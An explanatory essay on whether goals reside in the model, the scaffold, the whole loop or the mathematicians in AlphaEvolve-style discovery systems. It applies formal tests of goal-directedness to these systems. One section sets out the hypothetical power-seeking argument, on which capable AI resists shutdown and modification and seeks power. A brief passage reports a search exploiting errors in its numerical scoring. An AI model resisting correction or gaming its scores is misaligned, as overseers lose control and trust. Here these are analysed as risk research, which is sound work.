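# Where goal-directedness resides in scaffolded AI systems for mathematical discovery

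## What are scaffolded discovery systems, and why ask where their goals are?

A scaffolded discovery system is a computer program that searches for new mathematics, algorithms or designs by calling a language model many times and testing its outputs. In each call, the program sends the model text, the model returns text, and the model keeps nothing from the exchange. The scaffold, which many researchers call a "harness", is the program around the model. It determines what text the model receives, which tools the model can use and what happens to its output.

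The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 and tried on more than fifty open problems, questions that mathematicians have stated precisely but nobody has settled. By Google DeepMind's own count in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system matched the best known answer in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One improvement concerned the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, a new lower bound, but the problem remains open because a larger arrangement may exist. Google has since turned the system into a product. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for cloud customers in December 2025, and general availability followed in July 2026.

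Some researchers argue that any machine good enough at research will have its own goals, and that these will make it dangerous. AlphaEvolve produces publishable mathematics, but its procedure is so simple that it is hard to say whether any part of it has a goal.

### Fifteen circles in a square

Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, use a toy task that fits on a sheet of paper: place 15 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, who worked on larger versions of the same puzzle, writes the rules as inequalities. For a square of side 1, and a circle i with centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ:

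- rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ, so the circle stays inside the square;
- (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every other circle j, so no two circles overlap.

A scaffolded system divides the work into three roles. The proposer is a language model that writes the next candidate, here a short program that prints fifteen centres and radii. The scoring function, or evaluator, is a fixed program that checks the two rules and adds up the radii. The search rule selects which earlier candidates go into the next request to the proposer.

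Suppose the starting program divides the square into a four-by-four grid and puts a circle of radius 1/8 in fifteen of the sixteen cells. It scores 15/8, or 1.875. The scaffold sends this program and its score to the proposer with a request for a better program. The proposer returns a program that puts nine circles of radius 1/6 in a three-by-three grid and six smaller ones in the gaps. This scores about 1.859, so the search rule discards it. On the next call, the proposer goes back to the four-by-four grid and changes only the block of four cells in the corner with the empty cell. It rearranges the block's three circles so that each can have a radius of about 0.127. This raises the score to about 1.881, so the new program becomes the starting point for the next call.

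The outer loop is the part of the scaffold that repeats this cycle, and it can be very small. Sander's is about 400 lines of Python. Each round, it calls the model once, giving it the best program so far, a scoreboard, and the last twelve ideas with their outcomes. It keeps the new program only if the total score rises. AlphaEvolve maintains a population of programs and has a more elaborate search rule, but its parts have the same roles.

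When the task is to prove something, the scoring function can report whether the proof is correct instead of returning a number. This is possible with Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 solved and unsolved problems and used Lean once, as a separate step. They gave one of AlphaEvolve's constructions to a second AI system, which proved it correct, and a third system then rewrote the proof in Lean.

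### Four places to look for a goal

Something in the circle-packing system seems to aim for a large sum of radii. A thing is goal-directed if the outcome it tends to bring about best explains or predicts its behaviour, and if it adapts when it needs a different route to that outcome. A driver who takes the tunnel because the bridge is closed is goal-directed, but a ball rolling into a valley is not, because a low wall would stop it. On this definition, a goal could be in the model, the outer loop, the whole system, or the people who chose the problem and wrote the scoring function.

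The model is the obvious candidate, because the scaffold states the goal to it in words. *SeaEvo* (2026), which describes a related system, prints the prompt for a version with 26 circles. The prompt addresses the model as an expert mathematician, cites the sum of 2.635 that AlphaEvolve reached, and gives hints, for example that dense packings often follow hexagonal patterns. A model that receives this text may work towards a larger sum throughout the call, or it may just produce the sort of code that usually follows such a request. We cannot tell which from the prompt alone.

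The argument for locating the goal in the outer loop is that the scores go up. If we forbid programs that use grids, the loop will probably still find a good layout some other way after enough rounds, which is the kind of adaptation the definition requires. But the loop only compares numbers, and the same code would run unchanged if the scoring function rewarded small circles.

A whole system can have a property that each of its parts lacks. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with several modules. One predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, another generates plans that the first rates highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into sub-tasks. No module is trying to raise earnings lawfully, but together they plan to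 do so. It is uncertain how far this example applies to circle packing, because Carlsmith's company has a module that predicts consequences, whereas the circle-packing loop runs each candidate and measures the result.

The remaining candidates are the people who use the system. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed eleven mathematicians through three months and more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve. A user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and the scoring function, which AlphaEvolve cannot alter. The mathematicians seldom knew exactly what to ask for at first. They looked at the results, found that the scoring function allowed something silly or that the question needed reframing, and changed the set-up. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process "intentmaking". It is good evidence that the people have a goal and keep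 revising it, but it does not show that only they have one.

### Success, planning and goals

Three questions about a system like this are easy to confuse, though their answers can differ: what produces its success, what in it plans, and what in it has a goal.

In Sander's experiment, the loop beat the published records on ten of its twelve target sizes, for $27.72 in model fees, and the site that keeps the records accepted the results. According to his log, the simple solver the loop started from had broken all ten records before the model proposed anything. The model's proposals then improved the packings over fourteen rounds, raising the total score from 59.39 to 59.98. A reader who saw only the headline result would credit the loop with breaking records that its starting solver had already broken. This was a single run on one kind of problem, so it is weak evidence of how much models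 contribute in general.

Planning means choosing steps by predicting where they lead. A system can sometimes succeed without planning by using selection, which means producing many candidates, testing each and keeping the best. For example, a program could place fifteen circles at random a million times, keep the best legal layout, and do tolerably well without predicting anything. Producing a plan also doesn't show that a system was planning. Carlsmith gives the example of a language model that completes an excellent business plan from its opening words. The model counts as a planner in his sense only if it produced that text in order to promote some objective of its own.

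Having a goal is different from being able to plan. The need for winter food explains fairly well why a squirrel buries nuts in autumn, whether or not the squirrel can foresee winter. A system can also plan very well for a very narrow goal. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, as a planner, but notes that its model of the world covers only the board.

### The argument that this bears on

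The reason to keep these questions apart is an argument about catastrophic risk. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by three philosophers, call it the Problem of Power-Seeking. The version that matters for discovery systems has three premises:

1. Very capable research requires consequentialist planning, that is, planning that selects actions for their predicted effects on the state of the world.
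2. Systems that plan in this way come to have goals that reach beyond the task they are working on.
3. Such goals give a system reasons to gain power and to resist correction.

*The Problem*, a public statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends something close to premise 1. It holds that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. Plans keep getting disrupted, MIRI argues, so a system that finishes long and difficult tasks must anticipate obstacles and keep returning to its target after setbacks. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans at once when an opponent blocks them and keeps trying to win. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* applies this idea to science, arguing that AI with high-level ability in science and engineering will, by default, have goals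 or at least look from the outside as if it did.

Stockfish is less help with premise 2. It pursues checkmate relentlessly, but its calculations cover only the chessboard, so we need another explanation for why a planner's goals would extend beyond its task. MIRI's explanation is that developers reward behaviour during training and cannot directly install a goal, so a system may learn to pursue a proxy that happened to go along with reward. MIRI compares this to evolution, which "selected" for reproduction but left humans with a taste for sugar and fat.

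Premise 3 is often called instrumental convergence because the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals. A system that is switched off cannot finish its work, a system with altered goals will not pursue the old ones, and money or computing power helps with nearly everything. MIRI concludes that a sufficiently capable system would treat shutdown and modification as obstacles even without a survival instinct. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a superintelligence would prefer that humans not build a competing one, since it might then have to share.

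A discovery made by a fixed loop seems to bear on premise 1. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, which follow a path set by prewritten code, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. The circle-packing loop is a workflow. If workflows can improve on the best known answers to open problems, then at least some research gets done with no obvious planner in the system. One might extrapolate that better proposers and scoring functions could produce very capable research without the kind of planning that premises 2 and 3 assume. Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously (he put the chance of existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, and later at more than 10%), offers some support for this extrapolation. He thinks that claims that AI will need some capacity because humans use it for the same task have a poor track record.

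But the extrapolation could fail in several ways. The planning may happen inside the model during a call, where the loop has no access to it. It may also have come from the users. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when used by an expert on the problem than by someone else. Or the results may not be the kind of research that premise 1 is about. Georgiev and colleagues judge that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions already within reach of current mathematics, where the obstacle was the time needed to find the right combination of standard ideas, but that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that demand a deep new insight.

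I would give most weight to the consequences of failure. Carlsmith thinks planning is especially valuable in new and complicated settings that leave little room for trial and error. Circle packing allows a great deal of trial and error, because a bad layout wastes a few minutes of computing and harms nobody. Success at circle packing is therefore weak evidence about research where each attempt takes a year or cannot be undone.

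Fixed loops may also turn out to be temporary. Farahbakhsh and colleagues built AgentDiscover to promote the model "from proposer to planner", so the model itself chooses which past attempts to look at, what experiments to run and when to change direction. They did this because a stronger model working under a fixed search rule can improve only the candidates, whereas in AgentDiscover it can also improve the search.

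## How does AlphaEvolve find new mathematics?

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024. FunSearch already combined a proposer, a scoring function and a search rule. It produced new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to pick as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in every dimension without any three falling on a line. It also produced better rules for bin packing, the task of fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible.

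Both systems search among programs, even when the mathematician wants a geometric figure or a set of numbers. Georgiev and colleagues illustrate why with the problem of finding a network of 50 points that has as many links as possible but no closed circuit of three or four links. The usual method starts from a random network, adds or removes one link at a time, and keeps the changes that improve the score. Each step is fast, but the search often ends at a messy network that no single change can improve. The best network, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has a short description in code. Most of the messy networks probably do not, so a search among short programs tends to avoid them. Calling a language model takes far more computation than adding a link, but the search may need thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

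AlphaEvolve kept this design and expanded nearly every part of it. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language, optimize several scores at once and spend hours testing one candidate. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model outputs, while FunSearch used millions.

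FunSearch used small models and did no better with larger ones, which suggests that the model mainly supplied varied, working code and that selecting the best programs accounted for the rest of its progress. AlphaEvolve gives its models much more information and gets better results from stronger ones, so its models probably contribute more than variety.

### One cycle of the loop

The user's description of the problem can include equations, hints or whole research papers. The user also marks the parts of the starting program, or seed, that AlphaEvolve may change. The seed must be complete, but it can be very crude, with functions that only return a constant. The scoring function can return several numbers, and for mathematical problems it is usually short. In the network example, the scoring function would run the program, check that the network contains no forbidden circuit, and return the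 number of links.

From then on the loop can run without the user. In pseudocode:

```
archive.add(seed, score(seed))
while budget remains:
    parent, examples = archive.sample()       # search rule
    prompt = build_prompt(description, parent, examples)
    edit = model(prompt)                      # proposer
    child = apply(edit, parent)
    archive.add(child, score(child))          # scoring function
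return the best program in the archive
```

The archive is a database of programs with their scores and outputs. At the start of each cycle, the search rule picks one program as the parent, which the model will edit, and a few others as examples. Always picking the best program could lead the system to spend the whole run refining one idea, so AlphaEvolve's search rule draws on two older methods for preserving a variety of ideas.

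One of them, MAP-Elites, groups programs by features other than their score and keeps the best program in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples of these features. Suppose an archive of circle-packing programs separates short programs from long ones. The best short program is the four-by-four grid, which scores 1.875, and the best long one is the layout with a rearranged corner, which scores about 1.881. A loop that keeps only the best program overall would discard a new short program that scores 1.878. Under MAP-Elites, the new program replaces the grid, and the model may later receive it as a parent.

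The other method splits the archive into islands, which are populations that evolve separately. The scaffold copies good programs between islands only occasionally, so a successful idea on one island cannot immediately crowd out the ideas on the others. Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve's search rule in one sentence, as inspired by a combination of MAP-Elites and islands, and the code is closed, so outsiders know the rule's principle but not its exact settings. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source alternative, objects that the closed code makes AlphaEvolve's results hard to reproduce.

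Next, the scaffold assembles the prompt. In Google DeepMind's published example, where the task is to improve an image classifier, the prompt contains an instruction to act as an expert software developer, an earlier program with an average score of 0.513, the current program with a score of 0.624, and a request for a new idea. The scaffold can also vary the wording at random or add instructions that a model wrote in a separate step. It stores these instructions in a second archive and evolves them much as it evolves programs. The model therefore has some influence over its future prompts, although the scaffold selects which instructions to keep.

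The model replies with one or more edits. Each edit quotes an exact passage of the current program and gives its replacement, which the scaffold substitutes mechanically. In the classifier example, the reply opens with the rationale that the network has only three processing blocks, so adding more should let it learn more complex features. This reads like a prediction of the edit's effect, but whether it counts as planning depends on how the model produced it. The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many candidates quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied a better one.

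Scoring can start with small tests, and only programs that do well on them go on to harder ones. This saves a lot of computing, because fully testing one candidate can take around 100 processor-hours. A separate call to a language model can grade qualities the user cares about that are hard to express as a formula, such as a program's simplicity. The scaffold then stores the new program with its scores, and a later cycle may use it as a parent.

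*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve uses pretrained models without training them on the target problem. The models also keep nothing between calls, so anything that carries over from one cycle to the next does so through the archives. Google DeepMind shows one program for finding faster ways to multiply matrices that took 15 successive edits to develop, and no model call lasted longer than one of those edits. If something in AlphaEvolve pursues a goal over a whole run, it is not a single, continuous train of thought in a model.

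### A search inside a search

Calling a language model is slow, but scoring a mathematical object is often very fast. If each call produces one arrangement of circles, a conventional optimiser may find a better one by testing millions. Georgiev and colleagues therefore used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, where the model writes a program that looks for good arrangements instead of one that prints a single arrangement. The scaffold gives this program the best arrangement found so far and a fixed time to run, for example 100 seconds. The program's score is the score of the best arrangement it finds in that time.

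One search now runs inside another. The outer search is the loop described above, which looks for good search programs. The inner search is an ordinary program that uses no language model and may test millions of candidates between one model call and the next.

Each new program starts from the best object found so far, so programs that explore widely tend to do best early in a run, while those that make small, specialised refinements tend to do best later. Several programs often contribute to the final object, each improving on the previous one's result.

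In search mode, the evolved program is another place where a goal could reside. It works to raise or lower a particular number, and a good program changes its approach when it stops making progress. The model wrote the program and the loop selected it, but the program runs without either. However, it runs for only a minute or two, and all it can do is move circles around.

The mathematicians adopted search mode after a more direct approach failed. On the first problem they tried, they asked AlphaEvolve for a mathematical function directly. Because each call was slow, they made the scoring function also test thousands of simple variations on every proposal. This confined the search to variations they had chosen in advance, and the system kept finding highly irregular functions that exploited errors in the numerical scoring. They said the results highlighted their inexperience.

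Search mode has a cost, which is that people often cannot learn much from the evolved programs. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a general pattern, they used a "generalizer mode", in which one program must solve the problem for every size n and its score depends on how it does across many sizes. They tested this mode on a classic puzzle: how far can a stack of n identical blocks lean over the edge of a table? The answer, in block widths, is

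½ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n),

so with four blocks the top one can already clear the table completely. The mathematicians hid much of the context and asked for a list of positions that would do well on a scoring function. AlphaEvolve had the correct form of the solution after one or two rounds. In its reply, the model reasoned from the scoring rules. It pushed each balance condition to its limit and then worked out the position of each block from the blocks above it. The puzzle is famous, so the model may also have recognised it, but a blind search could hardly have reached the formula in two attempts.

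### One problem from prompt to result

An inequality about sums of random numbers shows how the pieces fit together. Pick two numbers independently between −1/4 and 1/4, using the same probability distribution for both, and add them. The sum lies between −1/2 and 1/2. How evenly can it be spread over that range? If f is the density of the distribution, the density of the sum at a point t is

(f ∗ f)(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx,

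and the problem is to make the highest peak of this curve as low as possible. Let C be the limit below which no choice of f can push the peak. The curve encloses an area of 1 over a range of length 1, so C cannot be less than 1. If both numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere in their interval, the curve is a triangle with a peak of 2. The value of C matters in additive combinatorics, where it relates to the size of Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two different pairs have the same sum.

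Mathematicians had already proved that C is at least 1.28. Proving an upper bound takes only one function with a peak that low, and finding such a function is the sort of task that suits AlphaEvolve. The function f(x) = 1/√(2x + 1/2) has a peak of π/2, or about 1.5708, which was once conjectured to be the lowest possible. Numerical searches then found functions with lower peaks. They cut the interval into equal parts and gave f a constant height on each part, which reduced the problem to choosing a list of numbers. Ten parts are enough to get below π/2, and the best search before AlphaEvolve had reached 1.50992.

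Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on this problem in search mode, with the height of the peak as the score. They also told it about a method from the earlier searches, which picks a promising direction for changing the heights and then moves the best distance that way. The programs that evolved from this advice chose the distance with a rule called cubic backtracking. They produced functions with peaks of 1.5053, 1.5040 and finally 1.5032.

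This lowered the known limit by about 0.4% and closed roughly 3% of the gap between 1.28 and 1.50992. The improvement is small but was apparently hard to extend, since Damek Davis later tried a range of other optimisation methods and could not improve on it. In separate tests, the most economical way to beat the earlier record was to run the cheapest model many times, which cost a few dollars in model fees.

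The mathematicians chose the step functions and passed the method on to the model. The model used the method to write new search programs, which carried out the numerical search.

A related problem shows how much can depend on when the mathematicians decide to stop a run. The goal is to make the curve f ∗ f as close as possible to a flat-topped block, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. A quick AlphaEvolve run raised the record from 0.88922 to 0.8962. Boyer and Li then independently reached 0.901564 with methods that follow the slope of the score. Their result prompted Georgiev and colleagues to let their own experiment run for longer. After a few hours, AlphaEvolve also arrived at slope-following methods, and several hours later it reached 0.961 with a step function of 50,000 steps.

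### What AlphaEvolve has found

Georgiev and colleagues report that, across the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. It found no counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, an open question about networks, or to several conjectures about polynomials. We learn little from this about whether those conjectures are true, because failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. AlphaEvolve also cannot show that a construction is the best possible, because that requires a proof about all possible constructions and the system produces only examples. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, which made it practical to try so many.

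Google DeepMind's earlier count covers similar tasks, and many of the improvements were small. For example, the best known upper bound for a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers fell from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result from 2025 concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two four-by-four tables of numbers by the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a shortcut for two-by-two tables, and applying it twice reduces 64 to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that needs 48. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed, but unlike this one, they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger tables. Google DeepMind counts 14 improvements on the best known number of multiplications across all the sizes tried.

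The same loop works outside mathematics if the user replaces the scoring function. When the score was the running time of a piece of code used in training Gemini, AlphaEvolve found a version that cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Other groups now run similar loops. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* builds on OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, to search for tables of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. AlphaEvolve itself has been on general release since 9 July 2026, and its commercial users have the same job as the mathematicians had. Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, asks them for a baseline algorithm and goals, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* adds that their code must already work correctly.

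### What happens when a part is missing

Google DeepMind tested the importance of AlphaEvolve's parts with ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time. One task was matrix multiplication, with five reduced versions of the system:

- without evolution, so that the model always receives the seed program;
- without problem-specific context in the prompt;
- without the evolving instructions;
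- with permission to change only one function, the one that measures error, instead of the whole file;
- with a single small model in place of the mixture of models.

The other task was the kissing number problem, where the researchers tried only the first two. They averaged each version's results over three independent runs, and the full system did best on both tasks. They conclude that every part makes a significant difference, but they published the results as curves without numerical values, so the sizes of the effects are hard to compare.

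The results suggest that AlphaEvolve's success depends on both the model and selection. The system did better when the model received the latest programs instead of the seed, and when it used a mixture that included a large model instead of a small model alone. None of the five versions replaces the archive with a plainer rule, such as always editing the best program so far, so we cannot tell from these experiments how much islands and MAP-Elites add.

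Georgiev and colleagues tested the choice of model on the inequality about sums. They compared 50 runs with a cheap model to 20 runs with one that cost about 15 times as much per unit of text read and 30 times as much per unit written. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to achieve the same result, and on a harder problem it could not find the most elaborate constructions. Yet runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included some calls to cheap ones. They suggest this is because weaker models add variety, even though their ideas are worse on average. That explanation is much more plausible for a scaffold that can easily discard bad ideas than for a system that has to act on every idea.

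### Who decides what

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls AlphaEvolve's method "goal-directed generation", arguing that a model generating code on its own is aimless and that the archive and the scores give it a direction. This argument has some merit, but an experiment by Georgiev and colleagues suggests that the score is not the only source of direction.

In the experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite q-by-q grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found only sets that were smaller than the full grid by an amount of order q log q. The mathematicians then repeated the experiment, changing only the prompt, which now said that a reduction of about q^(3/2) was possible. This is much larger than q log q when q is large. AlphaEvolve immediately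 began to find sets with reductions of that order, and eventually it matched the figure. The hint gave the search human direction that the score had not provided. It may have given the model a target to work towards, or it may have helped the model recall a construction from the literature.

The mathematicians supplied a good deal of the method, although Google DeepMind's diagram of the system has a human define the "What?" and AlphaEvolve figure out the "How?". One problem was to find small sets of whole numbers whose differences cover every number from 1 to n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} covers 1 to 6. The goal is to minimise the square of the set's size divided by n, which is 16/6, or about 2.667, for this example. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 unaided, but it reached 2.6390 after the mathematicians showed it code for a known family of sets.

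People also had to work out what the results meant. In one case, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made a certain inequality about polynomials true. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs, but it did not rule out all of them. When they studied the polynomials, they realised they had overlooked the effect of a condition in the problem. They conjectured two sharper inequalities, which Tang later proved. Georgiev and colleagues credit AlphaEvolve with noticing the oversight, but that seems generous, because the system returned polynomials and a disappointing score, and people worked out the reason for the score.

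Other AI systems proved that AlphaEvolve's construction of a three-dimensional Kakeya set, which contains a line in every direction, was correct, and formalised the proof in Lean. In four dimensions, Google's Deep Think system proposed a proof involving elliptic curves. This proof was too difficult for the system that writes formal proofs, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

The balance could shift. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that AlphaEvolve might one day choose its own search settings, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues have built a system in which the model runs the search. In AlphaEvolve, the main decisions are divided like this:

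| Decision | Person | Scaffold | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Chooses it and describes it | No part | Usually no part, though a Gemini-based literature search suggested one problem |
| Representation | Chooses whether to evolve an object, a general formula or a search program | No part | Chooses the method within that form |
| Score | Writes the scoring function | Runs it on every candidate | Can grade qualities such as simplicity, if the user asks |
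| Parents | No part during a run | Chooses them from the archive | No part |
| Edit | Can give advice in the prompt | Applies the edit mechanically | Writes it |
| Stopping | Sets the budget and can extend the run | Stops when the budget ends | No part |
| Interpretation and proof | Interprets the results and proves or checks most of them | No part | Separate AI systems write or formalise some proofs |

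## What would make the model, or the whole system, goal-directed?

Researchers disagree about what having a goal involves, so we can't tell from the division of labour between people, scaffold and model which of them has one. Four of their tests are definite enough to apply to the AlphaEvolve cycle. We can apply each test to the model during a single call, and to the whole loop (the model, scaffold and scoring function together) during a run.

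### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can explain the same system at different levels. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, summarise three of them. We take the physical stance when we examine a system's physical properties, the design stance when we examine how it should work, and the intentional stance when we explain it in terms of beliefs and desires. Someone predicting what a thermostat will do could trace the current through its circuit, read the manual, or assume it wants the room to be at 20 degrees.

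In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) adopt Dennett's principle that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. On this view, we don't also have to find a desire inside the system.

The intentional stance works for the whole loop. Someone who knows only that the circle-packing loop "wants" a large sum of radii can predict that a ban on grids will delay it but not stop it. But the design stance works almost as well. Anyone who reads the 400 lines of Sander's loop can see why the best score never falls.

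The model has no such manual. It consists of billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from them what it will write. If we assume that it is trying to do what the prompt asks, we can predict that it will write code that prints fairly large circles, but we would predict nearly the same if we assumed that it only continues the text. The predictions differ only in unusual cases, such as when a famous layout is not the best one for the size requested. A model that was only continuing the text might copy the famous layout, while one pursuing a large sum would look for something better.

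The main weakness of this test is that almost anything can pass it. Abel and colleagues point out that we could say a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. By the same reasoning, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. Mathematically, a goal that gives every outcome the same value is consistent with any behaviour. So the intentional stance needs a further rule about which goals count.

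### What if actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do, if its actions had different effects. The definition depends on what a system would do in other circumstances because a system can be ideal for some purpose by accident. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

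Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. If the mouse starts heading left, it has adapted to a change in what its actions bring about.

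Two further checks turn this idea into a procedure. The first tests whether the mouse adapts for the sake of an effect. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, a mouse that wants cheese has no reason to respond when the cheese moves. The second separates goals from means. If getting cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse should stop caring about the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

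The whole loop shows signs of goal-directedness. If we replace the scoring function before a run with one that rewards small circles, the loop ends with small circles. It also adapts to changes that aren't specified in advance. If the computer is half as fast, programs that relied on speed will score worse and others will replace them. The scoring function affects selection only through the programs' measured results. If every program produced the same packing regardless of its code, all candidates would tie, and a new scoring function would not change which ones the search rule favoured.

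The loop's goal is the score, according to the check that separates goals from means. Mathematicians care about the score because a high one may give them a new bound to publish, but the loop would run the same way if circle-packing results were no longer publishable.

The scaffold stores each program's score when it first tests the program, so changing the scoring function halfway through Sander's loop could leave the loop stuck. If the new function returned lower numbers, no later program would be able to beat the stored record. A person would notice within minutes that the old scores no longer applied.

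It is harder to say whether the model is goal-directed. Its weights do not change during a run, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that a policy learned by trial and error generally stops being an agent once training ends, because it can no longer adapt. But they also note that we can easily tell a human that actions have new consequences, and we can do the same with a language model. If we ask for small circles in the prompt, the model will write a program for them.

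This shows that the model responds to the request, but not that it does so in order to affect the packing. To test that, an experimenter could convince the model that the scaffold will discard its edit and print a fixed packing, and then vary whether the prompt asks for large or small circles. An agent whose goal was to affect the packing would have no reason to adjust its edit to the prompt, while a system that simply answers requests would do so anyway. Such a system might still have another goal, such as giving a good answer, but testing for that would require a separate experiment.

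Kenton and colleagues also apply their definition to the process that created a system. If a heater started to cool the room, its thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues infer that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. By the same reasoning, a scoring function and the mathematicians who revise it together count as an agent.

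Kenton and colleagues' analysis of actor–critic learning, a standard method for training game-playing programs, shows how a whole system can have a goal that none of its parts has. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses these estimates to choose an action. The actor adapts to get a high estimate, and the critic adapts to make its estimates accurate. Only the combined system aims at a high reward. One natural-looking diagram of the system treats only the critic as an agent, which implies that the system is not trying to influence its reward. Kenton and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect. Similarly, finding no goal in any of AlphaEvolve's parts would not show that the whole system has none.

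### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues' definition gives only a yes or a no, and that the answer can change when someone draws the same causal model in a different way. They return to Dennett's principle and turn it into a quantity, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares two ways of predicting a system's choices: by assuming that it pursues a particular goal, and by assuming that it chooses at random. The formula is

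MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, D is one of its decisions, Pa_D is the information it has when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. Each π* predicts how something pursuing the goal would behave at one level of skill, if its choices were otherwise as random as possible. The formula uses the level of skill that predicts the system's behavior best, so a system that pursues the goal clumsily can still have a positive MEG. E_π averages over what the system does, and the sum covers all its decisions. MEG is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

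In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese has an average log probability of −0.50, while guessing randomly between left and right has −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have the maximum MEG of 0.69 nats.

We can apply the formula to a miniature version of AlphaEvolve. There are four candidate packings. One is the best, with a utility of 1, and the other three are equally bad, with a utility of 0. For a single decision, the prediction π* gives each option a weight of exp(β × utility), where β stands for skill, so it assigns the best packing a probability of

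exp(β) / (exp(β) + 3)

and divides the rest equally. The value of β that predicts best is the one that makes this equal to p, the probability with which the system really picks the best packing. The formula then reduces to

MEG = p log p + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/3) + log 4.

A proposer that picks uniformly at random has p = 0.25, and its MEG is exactly 0. Now put it in a loop that draws eight times and keeps the best result. All eight draws miss the best packing with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10, so the loop finds it with probability 0.90. Its MEG is

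−0.095 − 0.340 + 1.386 = 0.951 nats,

and the maximum is log 4, or 1.386. The loop is goal-directed on this measure and its proposer is not. Changing only the number of draws gives the following:

| Draws | Probability of keeping the best packing | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.32 |

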